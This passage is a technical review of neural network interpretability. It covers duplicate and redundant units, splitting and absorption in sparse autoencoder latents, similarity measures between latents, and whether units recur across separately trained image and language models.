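| Animals (AwA2) | 85 | 80.3 | 83.3 | 84.7 |
| aPascal objects | 64 | 56.3 | 59.8 | 61.7 |

The full method scored highest on all four datasets. On the animals, it matched 48 of the 85 labels better than the plain network by at least 0.05, and 3 labels worse by at least that much. Its accuracy was about the same on the birds and slightly lower on the animals. The sparsity penalty alone produced 60% to 69% of each gain. This is consistent with the idea that rare activity makes meaningful axes easier to find, although the experiment does not test that explanation. Ali and colleagues report a single score for each method, so it is hard to tell whether the 2.4-point gain on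 the birds exceeds the variation between training runs.

The scores are also hard to interpret in absolute terms because they are not corrected for chance. Two independent attributes with the same base rate have an F1 equal to that base rate. The base rate can be high, because half of the learned attributes are true when a unit is *not* in a certain bin, and learned attributes can also be matched to the negation of a label. If a "not in this bin" attribute is on for 95% of inputs and a label is off for 95%, the attribute and the negated label have an F1 of 0.95 even if they are unrelated. Comparing networks with the same number of units and bins is safer than interpreting the scores on their own.

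Ali and colleagues call the task ill-posed in general, since different sets of attributes can produce the same classes. Scrambled codes pose the same problem, but with unlabeled inputs instead of class labels. The assumption that a small decision tree can produce the classes rules out some alternatives, but not all.

### Duplicates that mean something

A best-match score does not penalize duplicates, because it finds the best match for each label and each learned attribute separately, so two learned attributes can match the same label. Duplicates can even raise the score. For the balanced concepts A and B, a code made of A and A xor B scores 0.75. Adding eight more copies of A raises the score to 0.84, although the copies provide no new information about B.

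Other scores penalize duplicate units. The mutual information gap, one of the measures that Locatello and colleagues used, takes the two units that have the most mutual information with each concept and divides the difference between those two values by the concept's entropy. If the most informative unit has an exact copy, the gap for that concept is zero.

| Units | Mutual information between units (bits) | Mutual information gap | Best-match score |
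|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A and A xor B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Two copies of A and two of B | 1 for each pair of copies | 0 | 1 |

The mutual information gap scores four perfect detectors below a code with an obscure unit in it, while the best-match score gives them the highest possible score. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer follow-up to the study of 12,000 models, found that measures of disentanglement do not always agree. They can disagree because they treat duplicates differently. A researcher who wants to know whether units are meaningful should use a score that ignores duplicates, and count the duplicates separately.

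Bau and colleagues separately counted how many units in a layer matched some concept and how many distinct concepts those units matched. Both counts rose when they widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 channels. Widening it further, to 1,024 and then 2,048 channels, did not significantly increase the number of distinct concepts. But two channels that match the same concept are not necessarily duplicates. A match requires only a small overlap with the labeled regions, so one "dog" channel could respond to heads and another to legs without the two ever being active at the same position.

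The bar images of Makkeh and colleagues provide a clearer case. In each of the experiment's rare failures, two neurons learned the same bar. Both were as easy to describe as any other neuron in the network, but they had high redundancy and little unique information. Because there were only eight neurons for eight bars, this left another bar without a detector, so the layer could convey at most 7 of the 8 bits in each image.

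## Duplicates, splits and absorbed features in sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder usually has many more units than the layer it describes, so it has room for duplicates, unlike the eight neurons in the bar experiment. Its units can also fail to match concepts one to one in ways that a table of pairwise comparisons hides or misrepresents.

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the activations of one layer of another network, often a language model. The encoder multiplies the layer's activation vector by a matrix, adds a constant to each result, and sets negative or small results to zero. The results are the activations h₁, h₂, … of the autoencoder's units, called latents. Each latent i has a fixed direction dᵢ in the space of the original activations, and the decoder reconstructs the original vector as h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … plus a constant. Training reduces the reconstruction error while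 keeping most latents at zero, either by penalizing the sum of the activations or by limiting how many latents can be active. The average number of active latents per input is called L0. The method is based on the hypothesis that a language model represents more concepts (often called "features") than it has units, by giving each concept a direction that overlaps slightly with the others.

Latents are natural binary attributes, with zero as the cut-off, but their base rates are very low. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined an autoencoder with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, so the average latent is on for 0.36% of tokens. Two independent latents with that base rate would be on together about once in 77,000 tokens. Phi cannot fall below −0.004 at this base rate. Showing that two latents exclude each other would take about 1.7 million independent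 tokens after a Bonferroni correction for all 134 million pairs.

### Duplicates and splits

Suppose that two latents, A and B, are both on for the same 50 of 1,000 tokens:

| | B on | B off |
|---|---|---|
| A on | 50 | 0 |
| A off | 0 | 950 |

When two latents are duplicates, their phi coefficient is 1, and pairwise measures detect the redundancy. A penalty on the sum of activations does not prevent such duplicates, because two latents with the same direction, each active at half strength, have the same total activation as one latent at full strength. A limit on the number of active latents does discourage them, because the second copy takes a place that another latent could use.

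In a split, two latents cover different parts of one concept. Chanin and colleagues found a pair like this in an autoencoder for the first layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. One latent responded to tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and the other to tokens starting with an uppercase "L". If 40 of 1,000 tokens start with the lowercase letter and 10 with the uppercase one, the table is:

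| | Uppercase latent on | Uppercase latent off |
|---|---|---|
| Lowercase latent on | 0 | 40 |
| Lowercase latent off | 10 | 950 |

Phi is −0.02. Two unrelated latents with these base rates would be active together on fewer than one token in 1,000, so their co-activation table would look much the same. The counts therefore give no sign that the latents share a concept.

A concept label can reveal the split. If the label is "starts with L in either case", the lowercase latent alone has an F1 score of 0.89, while a rule that accepts either latent has a score of 1. Chanin and colleagues test for splitting by looking for this kind of improvement. They train a linear probe on the best latent for a letter, then on the best two, and so on, and count a split whenever one more latent raises F1 by more than 0.03. They don't think splitting is necessarily a problem, since both latents are easy to identify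 and the distinction between cases may be useful.

Pairing the inputs can also reveal a split. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) studies models such as CLIP, which place images and text in one space. An autoencoder trained on both often uses one latent for a concept in images and another for the same concept in text. Each input is either an image or a text, so the two latents are never on together. Lee and colleagues prove that, in an idealized autoencoder with enough latents, accurate reconstruction favors this split whenever the concept's direction differs between images and text.

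They then trained one autoencoder on images and another on text, and measured how the latents correlated across images and their captions. An image latent and a text latent that both responded to baseball had a correlation of 0.67, although the cosine similarity of their directions was only 0.58. In all four models they tested, the directions usually differed even for pairs with correlations of at least 0.8. The correlation is imperfect evidence of a shared concept, because an image latent for baseball bats would also correlate with a text latent for baseball. The same approach could work for the two L latents, by giving the language model each word in upper and lower case and checking whether one latent responds to the uppercase version when the other responds to the lowercase one.

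### When a general latent stops responding

When a latent splits, each of the resulting latents represents a recognizable part of the concept. In absorption, a latent seems to represent a general concept but sometimes does not activate when a more specific latent does. For example, an accurate "starts with S" latent should activate on the word "short". The autoencoder can use one fewer active latent by adding the "starts with S" direction to the latent for "short" and keeping the general latent off for that word.

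Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data. They gave each of four concepts a direction perpendicular to the others and formed each input by adding the directions of the concepts present. One concept was present in 25% of inputs and the other three in 5% each. When the concepts were independent, an autoencoder with four latents learned one latent per concept. They then allowed one of the rarer concepts to occur only with the common one, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S". Per 1,000 inputs, the two concepts now had this table:

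| | Specific concept present | Specific concept absent |
|---|---|---|
| General concept present | 50 | 200 |
| General concept absent | 0 | 750 |

The latents that the autoencoder learned had a different one:

| | Specific latent on | Specific latent off |
|---|---|---|
| General latent on | 0 | 200 |
| General latent off | 50 | 750 |

The concepts have a phi of 0.40, and the specific one always implies the general one. The latents have a phi of −0.11 and never occur together. Conditional probabilities identify one-way implications between accurate attributes, but they give the wrong answer here, because the probability of the general latent given the specific one is 0, while for the concepts it is 1. Absorption may partly explain why *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* could not build a hierarchy from conditional co-activation for one type of autoencoder.

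A short proof in the paper explains why training favors absorption. Let f₁ be the direction of the general concept, f₂ that of the specific one, and δ the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. When both concepts are present, the general latent's activation is 1 − δ. The specific latent's activation is 1, and its direction is f₂ + δf₁. The reconstruction is

(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂,

which is exact for every δ. The average sum of the two activations is 0.05 × (2 − δ) + 0.20, and it falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption. Absorption therefore lowers the sparsity penalty at no cost to reconstruction.

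In the proof, the specific latent's direction grows longer as δ rises. Many autoencoders fix the length of every direction at 1, so the activation has to grow instead. The sum still falls, to about 0.27, so the argument does not depend on letting the length vary.

In the Gemma autoencoder with an L0 of 59, the best latent for "starts with S" had an F1 score of 0.81. It was active for most S words in a test prompt but inactive for "short", where a latent for that word was active instead. Chanin and colleagues then set latents to zero and measured how much this lowered the model's score for the correct first letter relative to the others. The "short" latent had by far the largest effect. When they removed the part of it that pointed in the "starts with S" direction before repeating the test, the effect disappeared. The model was therefore using information about the first letter that the autoencoder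 had moved into the "short" latent.

To measure how often this happens, Chanin and colleagues looked for tokens on which a probe on the model's activations detected a letter but every latent for that letter was inactive. They counted such a token as a case of absorption if a single other latent had a much larger effect than the rest and its direction was slightly aligned with the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of tokens that the probe classified correctly. The rate was higher for wider and sparser autoencoders, but they found absorption in every language model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones for Gemma and a few of their own for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B.

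There is better evidence that absorption occurs than for how often it occurs. Chanin and colleagues chose the cut-offs in their definition by inspecting examples, and they consider the rate an underestimate because it omits cases with several absorbing latents or a weakly active general latent. The measure also does not work after layer 17 of Gemma, where the model has already moved information about the first letter to another token. First letters are also an unusual concept, since anyone can label them perfectly from the spelling. The rate could be quite different for concepts such as deception, which have no comparable labels.

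When a general latent is only weakly active, the result of a co-activation table depends on the cut-off for counting a latent as on. In another experiment with artificial data, Chanin and colleagues varied the strength of the general concept. When the specific concept was also present, the general latent's activation was 0.22 at a strength of 1, 0.12 at 0.9, and zero at 0.75. Without the specific concept, its activation was 1. With a cut-off of zero, the general latent is on for some inputs with the specific concept and off for others, but with a cut-off of 0.5, the two latents appear to exclude each other. A yes-or-no table cannot show that the general latent weakens, but comparing its average activation with and without the specific latent would.

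### Concepts that share a latent

If two concepts always occur together, the autoencoder may learn only one latent for both:

| | Both concepts present | Neither present |
|---|---|---|
| Merged latent on | 50 | 0 |
| Merged latent off | 0 | 950 |

There is no second latent to compare it with. The two concept labels would have a phi of 1, as the duplicates do, but they describe different properties.

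Sparsity favors merging two concepts into one latent when they always occur together. If the concepts have perpendicular directions of length 1 and are always present at strength 1, two separate latents have activations that add up to 2. One latent whose direction lies halfway between the concepts' directions can rebuild the same vector with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. Unless some inputs contain only one of the concepts, separating them would make the autoencoder less sparse and no more accurate.

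Weaker correlations can also cause mixing if too few latents are allowed to be active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, created inputs from five concepts, each present 40% of the time, so an average of two were present. The first concept was positively correlated with each of the other four. An autoencoder trained with an L0 of 2 learned the correct directions. They initialized another with the correct directions and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. Its latents for the other four concepts each gained a component of the first concept's direction. When the correlations were negative, these latents gained a negative component instead.

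The mixing lowers the reconstruction error. In a larger example with 50 concepts, an average of 11 of them present at a time, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that a trained autoencoder with an L0 of 5 had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one with the same L0 and the correct directions. They prove that when L0 is too low, the correct solution is not a local minimum, so training moves away from it. Autoencoders recovered fully when L0 started too high and was later corrected, but not when it started too low.

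These mixtures depend on which concepts occur together in the training data, so different training text could produce different latents for the same language model. A table of pairs is a poor way to detect the problem, because a latent can respond to roughly the right inputs while adding the wrong direction to the reconstruction.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose comparing the decoder directions instead. When latents contain parts of the same concepts, their directions overlap, so the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs should rise. In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the correct L0. They then trained autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The average rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Small sets of latents also best predicted human labels on more than 100 tasks when L0 was close to this value. Many published autoencoders have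 an L0 below 100, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used autoencoders are too sparse.

Predicting human labels provides evidence about meaning, but it does not establish a single correct L0. In the earlier study of first letters, single latents for Gemma had the highest F1 scores at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. The two studies used different autoencoders and tasks, and probes with several latents can combine parts of a concept that no single latent represents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that the same L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others. They recommend their measure mainly for ruling out clearly wrong values, because its minimum was broad in one of the Gemma layers.

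### Activation, decoder and causal similarity

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) compares three measures of similarity between latents. Decoder similarity is the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. Activation similarity is the cosine similarity of their activations across inputs, calculated without subtracting the means. Causal similarity compares how removing each latent changes the model's output on the same inputs.

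If two binary attributes have base rates p and q and are both on with frequency r, their activation similarity is r/√(pq). Like the Jaccard overlap, it does not correct for chance, but for rare latents it is usually close to phi.

Suvorikova and colleagues prove with two examples that activation similarity and decoder similarity do not constrain each other, even if the autoencoder reconstructs its inputs perfectly. In the first, a single direction varies in strength, and one latent represents it up to a strength of 2 while another represents it above 2. The two latents have the same decoder direction but are never active together. In the second, two perpendicular directions always occur at equal strength and each has its own latent, so the latents have identical activations but perpendicular decoder directions.

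The measures therefore disagree about the cases in this section. The table gives their values for idealized latents, assuming that different concepts have perpendicular directions and equal strengths:

| Pair of latents | Activation similarity | Decoder similarity | Causal similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two parts of a split concept | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A general latent and the latent that absorbed it | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
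| Separate latents for concepts that always occur together | 1 | 0 | Between −1 and 1 |

The last pair would look like duplicates in a co-activation table, but removing either latent would lose half of the reconstructed signal. High decoder similarity with no co-activation suggests a split or absorption, so it helps where the table of pairs fails. In real autoencoders, however, absorption can be barely visible in the decoder directions. The "short" latent had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the general latent's. If the two latents share only the probe direction, their decoder similarity is only about 0.07. The "short" latent was about five times as active, which offset its weak alignment.

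If the rest of the model responds linearly, causal similarity equals the activation similarity multiplied by the cosine similarity of the two directions' effects on the output, so its magnitude cannot exceed the activation similarity. The similarity of the effects can differ greatly from that of the directions, since perpendicular directions can have the same effect and nearly parallel ones can have opposite effects if the part they share does not affect the output. Real language models are not linear, so the bound is approximate for small changes and can fail for large ones. Suvorikova and colleagues also derive a more general version for models whose response varies with the input.

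Two split latents can have a causal similarity of zero even if they do the same job. The latents for uppercase and lowercase L might both make the model name the letter L, but on every input at least one of them is off. Removing a latent that is off has no effect, even without the linear approximation. To test whether split latents do the same job, a researcher has to compare the effect of each one on the inputs where it is active.

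### Comparing autoencoders with each other

Comparing two autoencoders for the same layer makes splitting and absorption easier to see. Suppose one autoencoder has a single latent for a concept and the other splits it into two equally active parts. The two parts never activate together, but each has an activation similarity of 0.71 with the single latent. With the frequencies from the absorption example, an intact general latent has a similarity of 0.89 with its weakened counterpart in the other autoencoder and 0.45 with the latent that absorbed part of it.

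Matching each latent only to its closest counterpart would miss this division. Suvorikova and colleagues instead use optimal transport, which moves quantities between two sets so that the total of amount moved times distance is as small as possible. Each latent's quantity is its share of the average squared activation, and two latents are farther apart when their activations are less similar. In the absorption example, the optimal plan moves 80% of the general latent's quantity to its weakened counterpart and 20%, exactly the absorbed share, to the absorbing latent. This result holds when only the latents involved are compared. In a full autoencoder, the plan may also move quantities between these latents and others.

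Suvorikova and colleagues applied the method to autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points. In a small model trained on children's stories, the words that most activated a latent from one run and a latent from another both included "mom", "dad" and "my". The plan moved 98.75% of the first latent's quantity to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of what the second received. A single similarity score would hide this imbalance. The shared words suggest that the latents are related, though Suvorikova and colleagues caution that the percentages alone do not show that two latents have the same meaning.

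The measured agreement also depended on the inputs. Across five runs of the small model, the average transport cost was 1.028 for stories about animals and 1.054 for stories about families, on a scale from 0 to 2. The difference is small but statistically clear, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.023 to 0.030. About two-thirds of it came from changes in how active the latents were, and the rest from changes in which latents were active together. The result did not generalize reliably to three larger models, with ten runs each, where the confidence intervals for the difference all included zero.

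Much of the disagreement between runs involved weakly active latents. Suvorikova and colleagues ranked the latents in the larger models by average squared activation. The highest-ranked latents, which made up half of the total, contributed 16% to 29% of the transport cost, while the lowest-ranked, which made up only a tenth, contributed 28% to 40%. An analysis limited to the most active latents would therefore overstate how well the runs agree.

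### Co-occurrence maps and overlap penalties

Some papers, including *The Geometry of Concepts*, use co-occurrence to map a whole autoencoder, placing latents close together if they tend to be on for the same inputs. Such a map can place duplicates together, but the two L latents won't tend to be closer to each other than to unrelated latents. Counting latents as co-occurring if both are on anywhere in the same passage would connect many split latents, because most passages contain both uppercase and lowercase letters. It would also connect latents that only share a topic, so closeness on a map built this way is not evidence of duplication.

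Other researchers try to prevent overlap during training. *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (Oursland, 2026) describes a small model trained on images of digits without a decoder or an explicit sparsity penalty. One part of the training objective requires at least one unit to match each input closely, another keeps every unit's output varying, and a third penalizes correlations between units. Oursland reports that the correlation penalty prevents redundant units and describes the learned units as prototypes of digits.

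A probe trained on the units identified digits with 93.4% accuracy, compared with 90.3% for a standard sparse autoencoder with twice as many parameters. Oursland notes that there were too few trials to support strong claims. The two models' objectives also differ in more than the correlation penalty, so the comparison does not isolate the penalty's effect. Probe accuracy also does not show that individual units match a concept.

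For an ordinary sparse autoencoder, a penalty on correlated activations could make absorption worse. In the example with a general and a specific concept, accurate latents have a phi of 0.40, so a penalty based on squared correlation is 0.16 for the pair. After absorption, phi is −0.11 and the penalty is only 0.01. The penalty therefore favors absorption, as sparsity already does, because it treats a true implication between concepts as redundancy. It has almost no effect on splits, whose latents are already nearly uncorrelated.

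Penalizing overlap between the latents' directions would instead discourage absorption in this example, because absorption raises their cosine similarity from 0 to 0.71. Oursland describes a related penalty on encoder weights but does not use it in the experiments. Penalizing overlap also has a drawback, since a network may represent related concepts with overlapping directions. The first-letter test could measure both effects by comparing absorption rates and F1 scores in autoencoders trained with and without each penalty.

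## Units that recur in separately trained networks

A high correlation between two units in the same network suggests that one of them is unnecessary. When the units belong to separately trained networks, however, researchers often take a high correlation as a sign that the units matter. A unit in one network cannot replace a unit in another, so the correlation is no reason to remove either. And if two training runs started from different random weights but still produced units that respond to the same inputs, neither unit is likely to be an accident of its run.

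*Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) hypothesized that different translation models learn similar properties, so similar important neurons emerge in each. The paper ranked neurons by their correlations with neurons in other models, which requires no human labels. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) holds that a feature should reappear between training runs to count as "real". Neither idea establishes that recurring units are meaningful, which requires separate evidence.

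### Matching the channels of two image networks

In *Convergent Learning*, Li and colleagues trained four copies of a network based on AlexNet on the same photographs, each from a different random starting point. The copies were almost equally accurate, at 58.65% to 58.84%. Li and colleagues then ran them on the same test images and calculated correlations between channels in the same layer.

This gives two kinds of matrix. The within-network matrix, used to search for duplicates, compares a layer's channels with one another, so it is symmetric with ones on its diagonal. The between-network matrix has a row for each channel of one network and a column for each channel of the other. Its diagonal has no particular meaning at first, because the order of channels in a layer is arbitrary.

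Li and colleagues matched each channel to its most correlated partner in the other network, allowing several channels to share a partner. They also looked for the one-to-one assignment with the highest total correlation. The two methods gave most first-layer channels the same partner. Where they differed, the one-to-one partner was often much less correlated. One network may use six channels for faces and the other five, which would leave one of the six without a counterpart. One-to-one matching can therefore make a duplicate look like a unit that failed to recur.

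Many channels had no close counterpart even with a free choice of partner. In the first layer, 17% had no partner with a correlation above 0.5. The share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% in the next three layers, then fell to 75% in the fifth.

Li and colleagues also tested whether groups of channels matched better than single channels. They predicted each channel in one network from a weighted sum of the other network's channels, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. In the first layer, the predictions used an average of 4.7 channels and had an error of 0.235, compared with 0.170 without the penalty. In the second, they used an average of 2.5 channels and had an error of 0.392, compared with 0.372. So some channels with no single counterpart in the other network correspond to a small group of channels there. In the deeper layers, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and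 Li and colleagues could not explain why.

### What the repeat with mutual information tests

Correlation can miss curved relationships, so Li and colleagues repeated the one-to-one matching with mutual information. They estimated it from 60,000 sampled activations, using bins that each held 5% of a channel's values and a separate bin for values at or near zero. Seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same. Li and colleagues describe the results as qualitatively the same and conclude that correlation is adequate.

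This agreement is a good reason to use correlation, which is faster to compute, when looking for the closest counterparts of image channels. It is a weak test of whether the two measures differ, because any reasonable measure will rank near-copies highly. Mutual information is more likely to help with channels that have no strongly correlated partner, and agreement on seven of the 96 first-layer pairs, all among the best matched, is little evidence about those channels.

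The result also does not carry over to binary attributes, because Li and colleagues sorted activations into up to 21 bins. When the bins hold equal shares of the activations, channels have similar entropies, unless a channel is mostly at zero. Their matching therefore largely avoided the low entropies that make mutual information rank rare duplicates so low, so it cannot show how often such entropies would change a ranking.

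### Universal neurons in GPT-2

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared neurons across five copies of GPT2-medium that had the same design and training data but different random seeds. They recorded activations on 100 million tokens. For each of the 98,304 neurons in one copy, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other four copies, then averaged the four values.

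Gurnee and colleagues then subtracted a baseline, which they calculated the same way but with the other copies' neurons replaced by random mixtures of neurons from the same layer. If a neuron correlates just as strongly with a random mixture, the two layers contain similar information, but the neuron has no particular counterpart in the other copy. They called a neuron universal if the difference was above 0.5, though they acknowledge that there is no principled threshold.

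1,253 neurons passed, or 1.3%. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in GPT2-small. These shares are low for models that differ only in their seeds, which should be the most favorable case for finding recurring units.

Gurnee and colleagues inspected many universal neurons by hand and wrote several hundred automated tests, each of which measures how much of a neuron's variance a label explains. They say that universal neurons "usually" have clear interpretations, but they don't report how many do, or how often the other 98.7% of neurons pass the same tests. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether recurrence makes a neuron more likely to be meaningful.

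The most common type of recurring neuron responded to a single word or part of a word. Others responded to the previous token, grammatical features, topics, or position in the text. Neurons for 18 of the 26 letters also passed the threshold. People can name all of these properties, but many are simple properties of the input that any model of English text might learn.

Many universal neurons had near-duplicates in their own model, including 105 neurons that respond to the beginning of a sequence. Correlation could therefore mark some of the same neurons as removable in a search for redundancy and as important in a search for universality. Few of these near-duplicates had duplicate weights, so Gurnee and colleagues suggest that they may respond differently to rarer inputs, or that the model averages their outputs to reduce errors.

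A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), tracked universal neurons through the training of five models. They appeared early, and over 80% were still universal at later checkpoints. Removing them significantly worsened the models' predictions, and removing those in the first layer had a disproportionate effect. The removal results are evidence that the models use these neurons, which correlation could not provide, but they don't show that a person can name what the neurons detect.

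### How few latents recur

Sparse autoencoders allow a stricter test, because researchers can train several on the same activations of the same language model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed and kept even the order of the data the same. They matched latents one to one by their weights, not their activations. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched it to the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each.

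Two runs on Pythia-160M with 32,768 latents each shared 42% of their latents, and two on Llama 3 8B with about 131,000 each shared 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of latents still appeared in only one. If every latent independently had a 42% chance of reappearing in each other run, only about 1% would appear in none of the other eight. Latents must therefore differ greatly in how reliably they recur.

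Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this directly with 96 autoencoders for one layer of GPT-2. They compared only decoder directions and allowed several latents to match the same latent in another run, so their percentages can't be compared with Paulo and Belrose's. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other runs. About half recurred in at least 95% of runs, and a tenth in at most 5%.

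Wider autoencoders tend to have a smaller share of latents that recur across training runs. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of latents with a match in another run was 91.8% for 512 latents, 87.0% for 4,096 and 54.5% for 32,768, though the widest also allowed twice as many latents to be active. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports an average of 93.3% for an autoencoder with only 15 latents. A high rate is therefore less impressive for a small autoencoder.

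The method of enforcing sparsity matters too. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several on the same layer of GPT-2:

| How the autoencoder limits activity | Average active latents | Variance explained | Latents in at least 95% of other runs | Latents in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the sum of activations | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Learned cut-off for each latent | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
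| Fixed number of active latents | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Every row uses the same language model, so the percentage of latents that recur does not measure the percentage of the model's concepts that are real. Delisle and Tan's results also support this, because removing one dominant direction before training made far more of the top latents recur.

Recurrence is somewhat related to meaning. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation of each latent, then tested how well the explanation distinguished texts that activate the latent from texts that do not. The average score was 0.72, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. Latents found in more runs had higher scores on average, but many of the others also scored well, so discarding every latent that fails to recur would discard some that can be explained well. For example, a latent that responded to abbreviated country names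 in citations of US Supreme Court cases scored 0.865, although its partner in the other run was almost unrelated to it.

The best argument for checking recurrence comes from a control by Gerasimov and colleagues, who trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. The share of latents that reliably recurred fell sharply, but automatic explanations could still score highly, so the explanations alone would not have revealed the failure.

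### What separate runs have in common

Two runs with different seeds still share their data, design and training objective, and any of these can make a unit recur. For example, if two networks learn to sort photographs by the exclusive-or of "indoors" and "shows a person", each has an output unit that is on for empty rooms and for people outdoors. These units match no ordinary concept, but the phi between them is near 1, even on new photographs, because both networks were trained on the same target.

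The inputs can also make units that detect different things look like a match. In the original 100 photographs, a wing unit in one network and a beak unit in another have a correlation of 0.8. With a threshold of 0.5, the wing unit would count as recurring even if the second network had nothing that detected wings.

Units in separate networks can correlate even without training. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, matched the units of image networks one to one and found higher correlations between two untrained networks than between two trained ones, at all but the narrowest widths. One likely reason is that a wide layer contains so many random units that most have a similar partner in the other network. Brown et al. also found that the correlation between two networks' remaining layers rose significantly when their early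 layers were identical and frozen.

A comparison with rotated units, like Gurnee and colleagues' baseline, instead tests whether the match depends on individual units or only on the information in the layer. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) used such a comparison and found that convolutional networks with different initial weights tend to develop similar, though not identical, axes. This is compatible with Brown and colleagues' result, since trained units can match better than rotated ones but less well than untrained ones.

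In language models, the advantage over rotated units is small. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) compared Pythia-160M with other language models using 627 sentences, matching units on some of the sentences and measuring their correlations on the rest. The average correlation was 0.27 for the original units and 0.25 after a random rotation, so rotation preserved over nine-tenths of it. The original units did better in all 12 comparisons, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Even two copies of Pythia-160M trained with different seeds reached only 0.30.

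de Varda and colleagues distinguish an axis that recurs from one that matches an interpretable property, and they tested both. The original axes also matched linguistic features, such as grammatical correctness and emotional tone, better than rotated axes did. Because these were separate comparisons, they do not show whether the units that recur are the ones that match a feature.

Autoencoders trained separately on the same language model also have that model's units in common. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* studied transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. In most settings, more than half of the features that recurred between seeds were neurons of the original model. A transcoder with a million features had only about 22,000 stable ones, close to the 20,480 neurons that the paper counts in the original model after accounting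 for sign. This recurrence shows that the transcoders found something in the model, but not whether a second language model would have the same neurons or whether those neurons mean anything.

Comparing networks with different designs and data would rule out more of these causes, but not all. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) points out that if the internal structure of networks mainly reflects their data, studying networks may amount to studying the data. A unit that recurs in every network could then reflect an unnamed regularity in text or photographs.

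### Concepts that do not recur

A meaningful concept can also fail to recur as a unit. Suppose one network has a separate unit for each of four independent concepts, and a second network rotates the same four signals so that each concept contributes equally to four units. Each unit in the first network then has a correlation of only 0.5 with its best match in the second, and none would count as universal under Gurnee and colleagues' rule. Yet a linear probe could recover all four concepts perfectly from the second network.

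Comparing whole layers would detect agreement between two networks, but it cannot identify the units they share. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines four studies of whether models converge on a common representation, all of which compare relations between inputs, such as which inputs have the closest representations. Rotating a layer's activations does not change the distances between inputs, so two networks can agree on all of those distances without sharing a single unit.

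Gerasimov and colleagues created a similar situation with artificial data. They built inputs from 100 known features in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty had directions spread across the space, while the other 20 all lay in one plane. Autoencoders trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost every time. Latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched the true features poorly, although all 100 features were equally part of the data. The autoencoders did learn directions concentrated in a similar low-dimensional region, but divided it up differently in each run.

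Similarly, in GPT-2, the rarely recurring latents from one run together covered much the same region of the activation space as those from another. Gerasimov and colleagues regard this as evidence for one cause of instability, which may not explain every unstable latent. Removing a set of stable latents harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

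Units that detect simple input properties do not always recur, either. Explanations of the unstable latents mentioned substrings 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for the stable ones, which more often responded to phrases and grammatical constructions. In Gurnee and colleagues' study, by contrast, the most common universal neurons responded to single words or parts of words. Recurrence therefore does not reliably indicate whether a unit detects something simple or abstract.
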